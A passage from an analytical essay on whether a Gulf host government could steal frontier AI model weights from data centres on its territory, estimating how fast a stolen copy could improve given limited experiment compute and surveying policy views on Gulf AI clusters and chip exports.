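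Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Taking this into account, Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration. One version of the calculation uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

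progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

This disagreement matters for a stolen copy because the weights can provide labor but not the chips for experiments. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. G42 was due to receive 100,000 Blackwell GPUs each year. Renting that many at an assumed $4 an hour per GPU would cost about $3.5 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's spending.

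If the host had as much labor as Anthropic but a tenth of its experiment compute, the formula gives

0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35,

or about 35% of Anthropic's current pace. With a tenth of both, the pace would be 10%. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because the AI researchers would have to run on the same chips as the experiments, and the host would have far fewer human experts to direct them.

At either 10% or 35% of Anthropic's current pace, the host would fall further behind every month. But if methods at Anthropic now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to, 35% of that pace would be about the speed Anthropic managed on its own before the acceleration, and 10% would be a quarter to a third of that speed. A copy held by a capable host would therefore keep improving, though it would be very unlikely to catch up.

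These figures are rough. Anthropic's spending also covers serving its customers, so a host with no customers might have more than a tenth of Anthropic's research compute. The host would have far more if the whole five-gigawatt campus were full of chips, though most of them would belong to American companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also say that taking over several data centers and combining them would not be straightforward.

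METR, however, measured a company that already had expert staff, training code, data and years of experimental results. Its findings are evidence that current models greatly speed up such a company, but not that a model could do the research without these resources. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

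A local copy is more likely to be useful to the host government if the developer trains models in the country rather than only serving finished ones there. The machines at a training site also hold the training code and much of the data, and a government that can read the weights can probably take those as well. The model there may also be more capable than any the developer has released. That difference matters because models may have become able to speed up research well before METR assessed them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

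Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, the developer's lead over a host with a small cluster might become so large that the old copy would hardly matter. The copy would matter much more if the United States decided to slow its own developers down for safety, because that decision wouldn't bind the host, which could use its copy to continue development.

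### Who thinks the risk is worth taking?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against Gulf training clusters in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He expected AI to become decisive for military power within a few years, and argued that a dictatorship with the clusters on its land could steal the weights or seize the machines, and that even an unspoken threat to do so would give it leverage. This argument depends on how much one copy can do at a critical moment, so the fact that models usually become outdated does little to weaken it. It looks stronger after METR's assessment than it did in 2024, although a few hundred stolen servers would still fall far short of an AI company.

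In July 2025 *Wired* reported on a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. Amodei still opposed large training clusters there, because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to dominate others militarily or to gain leverage over democracies. Taking their money seemed less dangerous to him, though he worried that the hope of further investment could make it harder to refuse other requests. This distinction between investment and clusters makes sense for training, but it does not protect finished models, including Anthropic's own, which Microsoft offers from its UAE sites.

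Egan takes a middle position, arguing that the United States and its closest allies should keep frontier training for themselves and give other partners enough computing power for less advanced work. Egan supports more data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with security measures and safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. The plan fits the evidence on how models age fairly well, since a host that copies a model from behind the frontier gets something it could soon download anyway. But it would protect the weights only if companies also kept their newest finished models out of those data centers.

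Carnegie researchers Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy focused on the number of chips. They wrote in May 2025 that exporting tens of thousands over two to three years would be a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers, and a million in the hands of one company could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. These limits make sense for a country that has to train its own model, but they would do little to stop it from running a stolen one, because even the national chatbot would need the equivalent of only 3,500 H100s if the model used 50 billion weights per token. The researchers also wanted legal guarantees from the host government and ways to verify them, which would address the weights more directly.

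By the summer of 2026, writers at Just Security thought Washington had given away too much of its leverage. The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return for easier access to chips. They said control over computing power could be one of the most valuable geopolitical assets the United States would have in the coming years. They also worried about model weights, but wrote more about Chinese access to the chips.

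Supporters of the deals rely mainly on the host's continuing need for American supply. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in May 2025 that the partnerships would "help lock-in the American tech stack in the region" and came with rigorous security guarantees. Lawfare agreed that the deals could tie the Gulf more closely to American technology, provided that Washington demanded commitments in return. The argument is that a country that keeps buying American chips and models has a reason to honor its agreements, and one stolen copy wouldn't change that. This is fairly convincing if the host keeps the copy in reserve, but less so if it secretly uses the copy every day while continuing to buy the new models.

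Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, promised regular audits, third-party checks and active oversight by the American and Emirati governments, according to Combs. That should help against smugglers and Chinese spies. But the Emirati government would be helping to guard the weights while also being best placed to steal them, so American inspectors would need to be able to examine the machines without asking the Emirati side first.
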